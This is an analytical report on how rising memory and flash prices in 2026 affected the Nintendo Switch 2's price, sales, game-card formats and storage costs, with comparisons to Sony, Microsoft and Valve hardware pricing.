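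Revenue for October to December was 806.3 billion yen, about 5% below the 847.7 billion that analysts expected, according to Rallies. Net profit beat expectations, but operating profit didn't. Naruhito Miki of the Japanese broker Nomura blamed weak sales of Switch 2 games for the shortfall against his estimate. Nussey (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Nintendo shares slide 11% as Switch 2 momentum fears grow*, that Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors also thought the new console was selling fewer games than its predecessor had. This criticism was serious because games bring in much of a console maker's profit.

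The outlook disappointed investors too. Nintendo kept its full-year net profit forecast of 350 billion yen, while analysts expected 406 billion on average. It had already earned 358.9 billion in the first nine months, so either it expected a small loss in the last quarter or its forecast was quite cautious.

Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026) linked the fall to "a big hit to margins" and concern about memory prices. If Furukawa was right that memory had no significant effect in that quarter, it had little to do with the margins Nintendo had just reported. Gross profit fell from 59.1% of sales to 37.4% over the nine months, largely because Nintendo was selling far more hardware, which earns less than games and rose from 46% of its console business to 70%. Bloomberg also pointed to American tariffs and the larger share of sales in Japan, where the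 console is cheap.

Expectations of higher memory costs probably contributed to the 11% fall in the shares. TrendForce had sharply raised its forecast for DRAM prices the day before the results, and Furukawa sounded more concerned on 3 February than he had in January. Kazunori Ito of the research firm Morningstar expected memory costs to reduce the console's profitability further from April. No one can say how much of the fall was due to memory rather than the results, because investors learned of both within two days. The analysts complained about profits, game sales and Nintendo's forecasts, and none of them blamed a lack of consoles.

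## What did Nintendo do about the cost, and what happened to sales?

Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 by 6% to 20% in 2026, depending on the region, and shipped far fewer consoles than in 2025. Much of the drop is because the 2025 figures cover the months around the console's launch, while the 2026 figures cover an ordinary spring and summer. Demand may also have weakened, but there is little sign of a parts shortage.

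### The price rise

Bloomberg reported in mid-February that Nintendo was considering a higher price, less than two weeks after Furukawa told investors that the company had made no decision. Nintendo announced the rise on 8 May, along with its annual results. Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material Fiscal Year Ended March 2026* (2026) gives these prices for its three main markets:

| Market | Old price | New price | Increase | In force from |
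|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Japanese-language version) | 49,980 yen | 59,980 yen | 20.0% | 25 May 2026 |
| United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11.1% | 1 September 2026 |
| Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6.4% | 1 September 2026 |

Japanese customers had 17 days to buy at the old price, and Americans and Europeans had almost four months.

The Japanese and European prices include sales tax and the American price doesn't. Without Japan's 10% consumption tax, the Japanese increase is about 9,100 yen, or $57 at the end-of-March exchange rate. That is only slightly more than the American increase, so excluding tax, the Japanese version is still about $158 cheaper than the American console, compared with about $165 before the increases.

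The increase is also too small to make the Japanese version profitable if Yasuda's estimate of a 25,000-yen loss was right. An extra 9,100 yen would cover little more than a third of that loss, even if retailers kept none of it. In the United States, Nintendo raised the price to $499.99, a smaller increase than the 15% Naidu had estimated in January. McKay had thought Nintendo might regret going above $500.

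### Why Nintendo didn't absorb the cost

Furukawa told investors on 8 May that the decision had no single cause. GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M* quotes him naming memory and other components, exchange rates and the price of oil. He said the increases differed because these changes affected each region differently.

An investor asked why Nintendo was raising the price in the console's second year, when it would normally be trying to win customers. Furukawa answered that the company still wanted to expand the installed base first and then sell games to it. Nintendo could have kept its prices and worked on making the console more cheaply if he had expected the higher costs to pass fairly soon. But he expected them to last for the medium to long term and thought holding the price that long would badly damage hardware profits, so Nintendo chose to "reflect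 a portion of our costs in the selling price".

In February Furukawa warned against reacting too much to short-term trends. His reasoning in May is consistent with that, because he had changed his view of how long memory would stay expensive. TrendForce was also still forecasting steep rises in DRAM prices.

Furukawa's phrase "a portion" meant that Nintendo would pay the rest itself. He accepted that the new price "raises the barrier for entry to a certain extent", but declined to say how many sales Nintendo might lose because of it.

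### The 100 billion yen

Nintendo's forecast for the year to March 2027 includes about 100 billion yen of extra costs from "rising component prices, particularly for memory, and tariff measures". That is about $667 million at Nintendo's assumed rate of 150 yen to the dollar, and more than a quarter of the 370 billion yen operating profit it forecast.

The cost comes to about 6,100 yen ($40) for each of the 16.5 million Switch 2s that Nintendo planned to sell. Memory must account for less than that, because the total also covers other components and tariffs, and because Nintendo also planned to sell 2 million of the original Switch, which needs memory too. Across both consoles, the cost is about 5,400 yen per unit.

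It is unclear how much of the 100 billion yen comes from tariffs. In a briefing question listed in Perfectly Nintendo's *Nintendo Financials (May 2026)* (2026), an investor asked whether the tariff part was the whole amount Nintendo expected to pay or only the change from the previous year. If it was the whole amount, some of the 100 billion yen was not a new cost. According to GamesBeat, Furukawa did not say which it was. He said Nintendo had worked out the effect of component prices from its sales plans and "procurement situation" and then added the effect of tariffs, and that it does not discuss the details.

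Nintendo later recorded a refund of about $300 million for tariffs it had already paid, which gives some idea of how the cost might split between tariffs and components. If tariffs cost the same again in the year to March 2027, they would account for 45 billion yen and leave 55 billion yen for components, or about $22 per Switch 2. This is only an illustration, since the tariff rates had changed by then.

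Both figures are well below the $74 increase in memory cost per console that Notebookcheck reported in February. Even if the whole 100 billion yen had gone to memory for the Switch 2, the increase would have been little more than half of $74 per console. The most likely reason is that contracts and existing stocks delay the effect of higher prices. Notebookcheck's figure described the cost by the end of 2026, while Nintendo's is an average over a fiscal year that began with memory and consoles bought at older prices. Furukawa said he expected the pressure on hardware profits to build gradually. If so, a console built in early 2027 will cost Nintendo more than the average, and the following year could be worse.

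The price rise probably doesn't cover the extra cost this fiscal year. The $50 US increase is worth 7,500 yen at Nintendo's assumed exchange rate, which is more than the average extra cost per console. But Americans and Europeans paid the old price for the first five months of the fiscal year, and the European increase is worth only about 4,400 yen after sales tax of roughly 20%. Retailers may also keep some of the increase.

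### Shipments since the launch

Nintendo sold 19.86 million Switch 2s in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. It had first forecast 15 million, then raised the forecast to 19 million. The last quarter was better than the company expected in February, and Furukawa credited *Pokémon Pokopia*, a game released in March, with bringing in new customers.

Sales have been much lower since then. The table combines Nintendo's May slides with Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material 1st Quarter of Fiscal Year Ending March 2027* (2026) and, for July to September 2026, Gamereactor's *Nintendo earnings* (2026). All figures are sell-in.

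| Period | Switch 2s sold (millions) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (on sale from 5 June) | 5.82 | |
| July–September 2025 | 4.54 | |
| October–December 2025 | 7.01 | |
| January–March 2026 | 2.49 | |
| April–June 2026 | 3.82 | −34% |
| July–September 2026 | 2.67 | −41% |
| October 2026–March 2027, needed to meet the forecast | 10.01 | +5% |

From April to September 2026, Nintendo sold 6.49 million consoles, 37% fewer than in the same months of 2025. That brought the total since launch to 26.35 million.

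Nintendo had expected a decline. Its full-year forecast of 16.5 million consoles was 17% below the first year's sales. In its May slides, Nintendo attributed the drop to the unusually strong launch year and the price rise. Neither reason involves a shortage of parts. Furukawa said Nintendo based the forecast on current sales and on how its earlier consoles did in their second year. If Nintendo meets the forecast, the Switch 2 will have outsold the original Switch in their first 22 months.

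### Too few consoles or too few buyers?

The 37% fall may be due more to high launch sales in 2025 than to supply or demand in 2026. The first half of the previous fiscal year included the launch, when fans who had waited years for a new console bought one within a few months, a surge that no console repeats in its second year.

Factornews' *Nintendo présente le bilan de son premier semestre 2026*, a French article on the results, calls the 41% drop normal after a launch. It adds that sales from January to September 2026 were only 13% lower than in the same nine months of 2025. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the Switch 2 wasn't on sale until June 2025, so the article is comparing nine months of sales with less than four.

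Comparing the two most recent quarters with each other is more useful, because neither includes the launch. Sales fell 30%, from 3.82 million in April–June 2026 to 2.67 million in July–September, so something other than the launch must explain the drop.

Early buying may partly explain the weak summer. Nintendo announced the higher American and European prices in May, so some customers who would have bought a console in the autumn probably bought one before September. Purchases in May and June would have raised April–June sales at the expense of July–September, but any made in July and August would have brought later sales forward into the July–September quarter. Retailers also had a reason to order extra consoles before 1 September if their own prices were about to go up. Early buying therefore helps explain the weak summer only if most of it happened soon after the announcement, and Nintendo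 doesn't publish the monthly sales needed to check.

The higher price may have put people off too, though some coverage gives it too much weight. The Engadget headline *Switch 2 sales fell by almost 40 percent after Nintendo increased prices* (Moon, 2026) implies that the price increase caused the fall. But Americans and Europeans paid the new price in only one of the six months that the figure covers. Sales had already dropped 34% in April–June, when the price had changed only in Japan, and only for the last five weeks.

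Japan's price increase was the largest and came first, so any effect on sales should be easiest to see there. In its August slides, Nintendo described sales to Japanese customers as "solid" after the increase. But the slides cover sales only up to the end of June, and customers who rushed to buy before 25 May would have raised sales in the same quarter, so this is weak evidence that the increase didn't hurt sales.

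In November an investor asked Furukawa whether the price rise was slowing the console's momentum. According to GamesRadar+'s *Zelda*, he replied that the effect had not been very large, because Nintendo had given people plenty of notice and offered bundles of consoles and games. GamesRadar+'s *No more Switch 2 price hikes yet, Nintendo president says* reports that Nintendo changed its bundles after the increase, which kept the average price of a Switch 2 fairly steady. The bundles suggest that Nintendo was more worried about finding buyers than about building enough consoles, since a company short of consoles could sell every one at full price and would have little reason to bundle them.

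The most direct evidence on supply is Nintendo's statement with its results on 5 November. GamesRadar+, citing Reuters, reported that Furukawa considered the company well placed to secure the memory it needs to keep meeting demand. GamesRadar+ infers that Nintendo has stockpiles, but the statement doesn't establish that, because a company with reliable suppliers can be sure of its chips without holding many of them.

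Nintendo has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, so its forecast is stronger evidence than its word alone. It kept the forecast at 16.5 million, which requires it to ship more consoles between October and March than it did a year earlier. By early November it would have known roughly how many it could build for Christmas. If it had been short of memory, it would have had good reason to cut the forecast then rather than admit the shortfall a few months later.

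It is harder to rule out that Nintendo planned for fewer consoles from the beginning because of the memory shortage. Furukawa's explanation of the forecast is evidence against this, and so is the figure of 16.5 million, which is more than Nintendo first expected to sell in the launch year. To the extent that the price rise put buyers off, the memory shortage did lower Switch 2 sales, though not through a lack of chips.

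By contrast, the analyst Serkan Toto said Sony's results, released the same day, could have been even better if the company had made more PS5 Pros available, according to My Nintendo News.

### What the second half requires

Nintendo needs to sell about 10.0 million Switch 2s between October 2026 and March 2027 to meet its forecast. It sold 9.5 million in the same six months a year earlier. If it only matches that number, it will finish the year at 16.0 million, about 3% short.

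That 9.5 million is hard to match because it includes the console's first Christmas, for which Nintendo deliberately shipped more than usual, and because the old price applied everywhere. But the company has more games to sell this time. It released *Nintendo Switch Sports Resort* in October and a remake of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* shortly afterwards, along with a special Switch 2 for the Zelda series' 40th anniversary. Furukawa said the anniversary console had contributed to strong sales in several regions.

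The remake sold 5.2 million copies in four days, as the news site Vertical Slice reported on the same day as Kerr (2026), in *Nintendo eager to avoid Switch 2 price hike*. That is about one copy for every five Switch 2s sold by the end of September. People who already owned a Switch 2 could account for most of those copies, so the game's success doesn't prove that the price rise isn't slowing console sales, despite what GamesRadar+ says in its headline. *Pokopia* supports Furukawa's case better, since he says it increased console sales in March. We won't know whether Zelda has done the same until Nintendo reports its October–December sales. It published the previous year's figures for that quarter in early February.

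### Profits and the tariff refund

Nintendo's operating profit for April to September rose 49% to 216.5 billion yen, even though its revenue fell 12%. Most of the increase came from sources other than the price rise, so it doesn't show that the higher price more than covered the cost of memory.

The United States imposed tariffs in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and later refunded them. Nintendo recorded about $300 million of refunds in April–June 2026 as a reduction in its cost of sales. According to the August slides, the company had mostly paid these tariffs itself instead of passing them on to customers. Furukawa had said in January that Nintendo's basic policy was to pass tariffs on as far as possible, so he seems to have found that difficult in practice.

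At the average exchange rate for that quarter, the refund was worth about 48 billion yen. Without it, operating profit for the half-year would have been about 169 billion yen, about 16% higher than a year earlier. Nintendo also attributed about 22 billion yen of the April–June profit to changes in exchange rates. Without either gain, the half-year's profit would have been roughly the same as in 2025.

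The mix of products also helped. Hardware made up 55% of Nintendo's console business in April–June, down from 79% in the launch quarter. This shift can raise the company's profit margin even when each console costs more to build. None of these figures shows how much Nintendo makes or loses on a Switch 2.

From July to September, when no refund affected the results, Nintendo's operating profit fell 16% to 73.9 billion yen and revenue fell 15%, according to Theriault (2026), in *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year*. My Nintendo News reported that the profit was below analysts' estimates. Lower console sales and higher costs could both have contributed.

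The forecast for the rest of the year is a stronger sign of cost pressure. Nintendo still expects an operating profit of 370 billion yen for the full year, which leaves 153.5 billion for October to March. It earned about 215 billion in the same months a year earlier. The company therefore expects to sell slightly more consoles at a higher price but make almost 30% less. Some of this may be caution, since Nintendo often forecasts low, but more expensive memory would also reduce profit as older stocks run out.

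### The chance of another increase

Many headlines in early November reported that Nintendo was not considering another price rise. Lilly (2026), in *No, Nintendo Did Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes*, pointed out that the company could still raise the price if the memory shortage got worse.

When investors questioned Furukawa, he said manufacturing costs were "trending upward", according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*. If they rise by "a moderate amount", he said, Nintendo will try to keep its prices the same by producing the console more efficiently and covering the rest of the increase itself. If it can't absorb the increase over the medium to long term and still keep "a healthy profit structure", it will have to consider raising prices.

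This is much the same test he applied in May. He didn't say how large an increase would still count as moderate, but in May about 100 billion yen a year, with no end in sight, was too much.

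## How does the shortage reach the games themselves?

Expensive flash memory raises the cost of putting Switch 2 games on cards and of storing downloaded games. In December 2026 Nintendo confirmed that a new Kirby game would come on a card with no game data, and by then one large memory card had nearly doubled in price. But there is little evidence that storage prices have made owners buy fewer games.

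### Who pays for the flash

A full game card holds the whole game in flash memory, and the console runs the game straight from the card. A game-key card holds no game data, so the player has to download the game. The downloaded game runs only with the card inserted, so the owner can still lend or resell the card. Nintendo also sells games as ordinary downloads from its online shop.

With a full card, Nintendo supplies the flash and charges the publisher for the card. With a game-key card or a download, the player supplies it, either from the console's 256 gigabytes or by buying a memory card. Haddick (2026), in *Why Even Nintendo Is Releasing Games On Game Key Cards*, relays figures from Game File, a newsletter by the journalist Stephen Totilo, on how the money from a $60 game is divided:

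| Format | Retailer's share | Paid to Nintendo | Left for the publisher | Who supplies the flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full card, 64 GB | about $18 | $17–20 | $22–25 | Nintendo |
| Game-key card, game of 25–100 GB | about $18 | about $10 | about $30 | the player |
| Download | none | $18 | $42 | the player |

A publisher therefore keeps $5 to $8 more per copy by choosing a game-key card over a full one, and it may not lose any sales. The president of the Japanese publisher Nippon Ichi Software said he saw no difference in sales between the two formats (My Nintendo News, *NIS president says they "don't see a difference" with Game-Key Card sales*, 2026). Another publisher, XSEED, expects game-key cards to stay as pressure to choose the cheaper option grows (Norman, *Pressure To Go For The Cheaper Option Grows*, 2026).

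Nintendo announced game-key cards in April 2025, before memory prices rose sharply, so the shortage isn't the original reason for them. TechRadar's *Nintendo says its divisive Game-Key Cards will help 'future-proof' the Switch 2* quotes Nate Bihldorff, an executive at Nintendo of America, who said the cards were for publishers whose games were too big to fit on a card. A former Capcom developer named Sugimori gave two other reasons, according to AUTOMATON: they make piracy harder and reduce the risk of unsold stock.

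### What "twice as costly" refers to

The Game File figures led to headlines in early December that a full card costs up to twice as much as a game-key card. Reynolds (2026) treats the $17–20 as a manufacturing cost in *Report Indicates That Physical Switch 2 Games Are Very Expensive To Produce*. TechSpot's headline, *NAND shortages are making Switch 2 game cards up to twice as costly*, also refers to cost, but the article explains that the cost is what publishers pay Nintendo.

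That fee differs from both the cost of production and the retail price. Part of it must be a charge for selling on the console, because Nintendo charges more for a game-key card when the download is larger, even though the card holds no game data either way. The $9 or so that publishers pay for a PlayStation or Xbox disc, which contains no memory chips, probably includes a similar charge.

Customers have mostly not seen the difference in the prices they pay. *The Cost of Ownership*, a comparison by the price-tracking site Deku Deals, found a median retail price of $59.99 in North America for both kinds of card.

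Nintendo's cost for a full card is unknown, but the price of flash gives some idea of the pressure on it. TechSpot, citing the site Nintendo Patents Watch, reports that Switch 2 cards use a common type of flash called 3D TLC NAND. The spot price of a 64-gigabyte (512-gigabit) chip of this type rose from $2.85 in September 2025 to $20.08 a year later. A company buying at that price would pay as much for the chip as publishers pay for the finished card.

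Nintendo presumably buys under contract and pays less. It may also have bought early. The value of its raw materials and supplies rose 154% over the same year, to 337.4 billion yen, but that total probably includes console parts too, and some of the rise may come from higher prices rather than more chips.

Haddick suggests that Nintendo may have kept its fees steady while flash became more expensive. If so, it has a strong reason to steer publishers away from full cards. Ryan Brown of the publisher Lost in Cult claims that Nintendo is already being "forceful" about this. In November, Furukawa told investors that component prices affected game cards too, but that the impact was "more limited than for hardware", according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo talked about use of Game-Key Cards in its latest financial results* (2026). He added that Nintendo sets the price of each game individually.

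### Kirby and the World Beyond

Nintendo confirmed on 1 December that *Kirby and the World Beyond*, due in March 2027, would come on a game-key card. This angered many fans because the company had earlier indicated that its own games would come on full cards. TechSpot calls it the first game published entirely by Nintendo to use the format, although *Pokémon Pokopia*, which Nintendo helped publish, used it earlier.

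The boxed version costs $80, $10 more than the download, but Nintendo may earn less from it. If shops take their usual 30%, Nintendo receives $56 from a boxed copy, before the cost of making it, and $70 from a download.

Cost is a plausible reason for the choice of format, but Nintendo hasn't cited it. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo responds to Kirby game-key card backlash*, the company said only that it picks "the most suitable format for each game based on its content".

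A $17–20 card is also a poor comparison for Kirby. The game takes up 9.7 gigabytes, so it would fit on one of the 16-gigabyte cards that Nintendo now offers, for which Game File has no price. *Metroid Ravenous*, another Nintendo game, takes up 20.2 gigabytes and comes on a full card.

The reason may instead be technical. The console reads its internal storage faster than a game card, but players can't install a full-card game there. Haddick and TechSpot both suggest that Kirby's open world may need the faster storage. *Metroid Ravenous* is a 2D game and probably needs less speed. It's hard to say which reason mattered more without knowing what Nintendo pays for a small card.

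### Macronix leaves the cartridge business

Memory makers' preference for data centres may also affect the supply of game cards, mainly for the original Switch. The Taiwanese company Macronix is the main supplier of chips for that console's cards. These chips are a form of read-only memory (ROM), which players can't overwrite. On 27 October 2026 Macronix said it would gradually wind down its ROM business to concentrate on memory for data centres (Yamanaka, 2026, *Nintendo Switchの「ゲームカード」製造を支えてきた大手マクロニクス、ROM事業から段階的に撤退へ*, in Japanese).

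The news spread in early November, after David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, posted about it and said Macronix made chips for both consoles' cards. But GamesRadar+ reported that the company makes parts for the first Switch's cards and not for Switch 2 games. Output Lag's *Nintendo's main Switch cartridge chip maker is quitting ROM* (2026) concluded that Switch 2 cards seem to come mostly from other makers.

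If Nintendo Patents Watch is right about the type of flash in Switch 2 cards, the end of Macronix's ROM business should make little difference to them. But TechSpot says it is unclear how much of the cards' memory comes from Macronix, so a small effect is possible. It also notes that the Japanese chipmaker Rohm and its subsidiary Lapis still supply Nintendo.

Nintendo still sells more games for the first Switch than for the Switch 2, with 65.73 million sold between April and September 2026 compared with 24.49 million, according to Kleffmann (2026) in *Nintendo (H1 FY27)*. Those totals include downloads, which need no card. Macronix is also leaving in stages, and Gibson expects game cards to be around for some time.

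### Large games and memory cards

Large games are the most exposed to flash prices in every format. On a full card they need a bigger chip, and as a download they use more of the player's storage. *Final Fantasy VII Rebirth* needs just over 100 gigabytes, too much for a 64-gigabyte card, and *Final Fantasy XIV* needs 117. Together they would fill about 85% of the Switch 2's built-in storage, not counting system software.

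Players who run out of storage have to buy a microSD Express card, which is newer and faster than the kind the first Switch used. The table combines US prices from Tom's Guide's *Nintendo Switch 2 is 'under threat from soaring prices for data storage'* (early 2026) and GamesRadar+'s *Just as I had feared, Switch 2 SD cards have not been spared* (31 July).

| Card | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
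|---|---|---|---|
| Onn (Walmart's own brand), 256 GB | $36 (mid-2025) | $46 (early 2026) | +28% |
| Onn, 512 GB | $66 (mid-2025) | $84 (early 2026) | +27% |
| SanDisk, 256 GB | $60 (2025) | $60 (early 2026) | none |
| Samsung, Nintendo-licensed | $60 (2025) | $60 (early 2026) | none |
| PNY, 512 GB | $113.99 (list price) | $146.16 (6 February 2026) | +28% |
| PNY, 1 TB | $199.99 (March 2026) | $371.99 (31 July 2026) | +86% |

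The price increases were uneven, and in early 2026 a careful buyer could still avoid them. By the end of July, the space for a 100-gigabyte game on the PNY 1-terabyte card cost about $37, up from $20 in March. That is more than half the price of a $60 game. The contract price of a flash chip used in memory cards fell in November, which may bring some relief, though shops could take months to lower their prices.

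Developers can reduce these costs by making their games smaller. A smaller game may fit on a cheaper card, and one under 25 gigabytes may qualify for a lower fee on a game-key card. Using less DRAM while the game runs would not save anyone money, because every Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of it. It is unclear whether any studio has changed a game's memory use because of prices.

### Are owners buying fewer games?

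In early 2026 Bloomberg reported that storage prices were threatening sales of Switch 2 games. Its main evidence was that Nintendo had sold an average of 2.18 games per Switch 2 by the end of December 2025, when it had shipped 17.37 million consoles. The first Switch had averaged 3.88 games at about the same number of consoles, according to Knight's *Surging NAND costs could hurt Nintendo Switch 2 software sales*. To connect this with storage, Bloomberg quoted a player in Tokyo who used to buy games "on a whim" but had become more careful because the console filled up so quickly.

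The gap is large, but the timing makes rising storage prices an unlikely cause. Bloomberg's figures end in December 2025, before the price of PNY's 512-gigabyte card jumped in February 2026. PNY's 1-terabyte card still cost $199.99 in March. The Tokyo player's complaint is also partly about the size of games, which would have filled 256 gigabytes even if memory cards had stayed cheap.

In this comparison, early buyers of the first Switch also had longer to build up a collection, because that console took about a year to reach 17 million units, while the Switch 2 took seven months. They also had to start from nothing, because the first Switch couldn't play games made for its predecessors. The Switch 2 runs most games for the first Switch, and Furukawa told Nintendo's investors in February that some people were returning to *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a game from 2020, on the new console.

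Some of the 17.37 million consoles were also still in shops. Dividing the same number of games by the roughly 15 million consoles customers had bought by late December gives about 2.5 games per console, although some of the games were probably still in shops too.

Bundles raise the average. Nintendo's count includes about 12.2 million Switch 2 games that came with another product, usually the console. Without them, the average falls to about 1.5 games. But someone who gets a game with the console has less reason to buy another straight away.

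Later figures are mixed. By the end of September 2026 Nintendo had sold 73.21 million Switch 2 games, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026), or 2.78 per console. Some increase in games per console was inevitable, because owners keep buying games. Sales of Switch 2 games between April and September were 18.8% higher than a year earlier, but by the end of that period there were about two and a half times as many consoles. Purchases per owner had therefore fallen, which is normal after a launch in which nearly everyone bought at least one game.

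Nintendo's digital sales rose 90% in April–June 2026, according to *Nintendo Releases First Quarter Results For 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Theriault, 2026), and Theriault later reported a 36% rise for July–September. This suggests that storage prices weren't putting people off, since downloads should have suffered first. But digital sales cover both consoles, and the biggest new game of April–June, *Tomodachi Life: Living the Dream*, was for the first Switch. Expensive storage could still be holding back the largest Switch 2 games without showing up in these totals.

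## How did Sony, Microsoft and Valve handle the consoles already on sale?

Sony, Microsoft and Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam, all raised their hardware prices in 2026, by 18% to 46% in the United States. Only Valve said outright that a parts shortage had cut its production. Sony came close to saying so when it based its PlayStation 5 sales plans on how much memory it could buy at an acceptable price.

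The table gives US prices before sales tax. The earlier prices come from The Shortcut's *PS5 price increase takes place in April* for Sony, Windows Central's *Microsoft and Xbox announce another console price hike* for Microsoft, and HotHardware's *Valve's Massive Steam Deck OLED Price Hike Hits Ghost Inventory Online* for Valve's Steam Deck handheld.

| Console | Old price | New price | Increase | In force from |
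|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% | 2 April 2026 |
| PlayStation 5 Digital Edition | $499.99 | $599.99 | 20% | 2 April 2026 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% | 2 April 2026 |
| Steam Deck OLED, 512 GB | $549 | $789 | 44% | mid-2026 |
| Steam Deck OLED, 1 TB | $649 | $949 | 46% | mid-2026 |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% | 1 August 2026 |
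| Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $449.99 | $599.99 | 33% | 1 August 2026 |
| Xbox Series X Digital, 1 TB | $599.99 | $749.99 | 25% | 1 August 2026 |
| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $649.99 | $799.99 | 23% | 1 August 2026 |
| Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | 1 September 2026 |

Since September, none of these machines has had a US list price below $499.99. The price increases don't reliably reflect how much memory each console contains. The 1-terabyte Series S and the Series X both went up by $150, although the Series X has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and the Series S has 10.

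### Sony's price rise

Sony announced its price increase on 27 March. In a PlayStation blog post, it attributed the increase to "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" and did not mention memory. Sources outside the company have linked the increase to memory, including the chip analysts TechInsights in *Memory Cost Boss Fight* (2026).

They are probably right. Sony had already added $50 to each model in the United States in August 2025, when people usually blamed American tariffs for higher console prices. This time it also raised prices in Britain, the rest of Europe and Japan, where a PlayStation 5 now costs 97,980 yen. American tariffs don't apply to consoles sold in Japan. Sony could have spread the cost of tariffs across all its markets, but it was also buying memory in the quarter when TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to nearly double.

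### Did Sony have enough memory?

Some headlines overstated Sony's statements about its memory supply. In February, Sony told investors that it was in a position to secure the "minimum quantity necessary" for the 2026 holiday season and would negotiate for more, according to a transcript on the site Stock Alarm.

In May, Totoki said Sony had enough supply for the rest of 2026 but that console prices could change if costs kept rising, according to TweakTown's *Sony has enough PS5 stock for 2026*. Barchart's *Sony Q4 earnings call highlights* reports that he expected to contain the effect of memory costs until March 2027 and was still negotiating for the period after that.

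On the same call, Sony said it would base its PlayStation 5 sales plan on the memory it could buy "at reasonable prices", as quoted in Engadget's *Sony PS5 sales fall off a cliff amid memory shortages*, and that it expected hardware to be about as profitable as the year before. Sony was bound to have enough memory for that plan, so neither the May statement nor the similar one in July shows whether it could have sold more consoles with cheaper chips.

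Sony therefore faces both a shortage and higher costs. It could presumably have bought more GDDR6 by paying more, but it chose to protect its margin. This fits Totoki's remark in August that the company no longer needed to sell the console aggressively.

### PlayStation 5 sales through November

Sony sold 1.5 million PlayStation 5s between January and March 2026, compared with 2.8 million a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *PS6 Launch Timing Remains Undecided as Memory Shortages Persist*. The April price rise can't have caused this 46% fall, because Sony announced the new prices only four days before the quarter ended, which if anything gave people a reason to buy sooner.

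The console's age is one likely cause. Sony had told investors in February that unit sales were declining in the second half of the console's life, and that the holiday market had been harder than it expected. Sony may also have shipped fewer consoles in a quiet quarter to save memory for Christmas, though it hasn't said so.

Sony had sold 97.9 million PS5s by the end of September, according to Kerr (2026), in *Lifetime PS5 sales hit 97.9 million units*. It had sold 93.7 million by March, so it sold about 4.2 million in the six months after the price rise, about a third fewer than the 6.4 million it sold in the same months of 2025. The decline was smaller than in January to March, even though the console now cost $100 more. The higher price probably put some people off, but sales were already falling before it.

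Sony's games business did well despite this. The company was selling more games, and on 5 November it again raised its full-year forecast for PlayStation (Nelva, 2026, *PS5 Sales Pass 97.9 Million Units*).

The evidence of an actual shortage is strongest for the autumn. Dent (2026), in *Sony is selling more PS5 games*, described PlayStation 5 consoles as "expensive and hard to get" and Sony as struggling to meet demand. Serkan Toto's comment that Sony could have done even better with more PS5 Pros also suggests a shortage. The Pro would be a sensible model to hold back if memory was tight, because it has more DRAM than the current standard model and twice the storage, at 2 terabytes. But Toto is an outside analyst, and Sony hasn't said that it cut Pro production to save memory. Kerr reported that Sony described its talks with memory suppliers as productive.

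### Microsoft's price rise

Microsoft was much more direct about the reason for its price increases. Xbox (2026) announced on 25 June that consoles with 512 gigabytes of storage would cost $100 more from 1 August, and those with 1 terabyte $150 more. The company said it had spent several months looking for alternatives with suppliers, but that storage and memory prices for consoles had risen "by more than 2.5x" and it expected further increases.

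Microsoft is the only console maker to have given a public figure for the rise. It didn't say what starting date it used, or whether it meant the prices it pays itself. By TrendForce's forecasts, contract prices rose about threefold for DRAM and 2.7-fold for NAND flash in the first half of 2026 alone. Microsoft's figure is a little lower than either, which would make sense if some of its older contracts were still running.

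There is no reason to assume that the $100 increase exactly covered a 2.5-fold rise in the cost of memory and storage, but if it did, those parts would originally have cost about $67 in a 512-gigabyte Xbox. Microsoft said the shortage was particularly hard on consoles because, unlike phones and computers, they typically sell "for less than they cost to make". Companies that profit on their devices raised prices too. Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026) reported that Apple raised some MacBook and iPad prices by as much as 25% on the same day, also because of memory costs.

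This was the third Xbox price increase in about 13 months (Stewart, 2026, *Xbox Consoles Are Getting Another Price Increase In August*). Windows Central attributes the two increases in 2025 largely to tariffs. TweakTown's *Xbox price increased in US for second time this year* also mentions component costs in connection with the October increase, which applied only in the United States and added $20 to $70. The 2026 increase is worldwide, so tariffs explain it poorly, as they do Sony's.

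Microsoft also stopped selling its 2-terabyte Series X, the model that used the most flash memory, without giving a reason. That console had cost $800 since October 2025, and a Series X with half the storage now costs the same.

The rest of the announcement was about helping people afford an Xbox. Microsoft offered interest-free financing for up to 12 months, refurbished consoles for as much as $100 off, and a trade-in scheme that would let shops resell used consoles at lower prices. The trade-in scheme would also help in a shortage, because a used console needs no new memory. Microsoft described a rise in cost and prepared for weaker demand, but it didn't say it was short of chips.

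### The Steam Deck runs out

Every version of Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld PC that plays games from Steam, was sold out in the United States early in 2026, according to HotHardware's *Valve Confirms Steam Deck OLED Is The Latest Memory Supply Crunch Victim*. Valve had confirmed in December that it had discontinued the cheapest version, priced at $399. It warned on the product page that the two remaining models, which have OLED screens, might be out of stock intermittently in some regions because of "memory and storage shortages".

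Valve named the parts it was short of, and customers in its largest market could see that there was nothing to buy. Nintendo never said anything similar about the Switch 2.

When the Steam Deck OLED came back on sale, it cost $240 or $300 more. Valve cited "rising memory and storage costs" and said the machine hadn't changed. The increase came between Nintendo's announcement in May, which PocketGamer.biz's *The Steam Deck OLED returns with up to $300 price increase* mentions, and late July.

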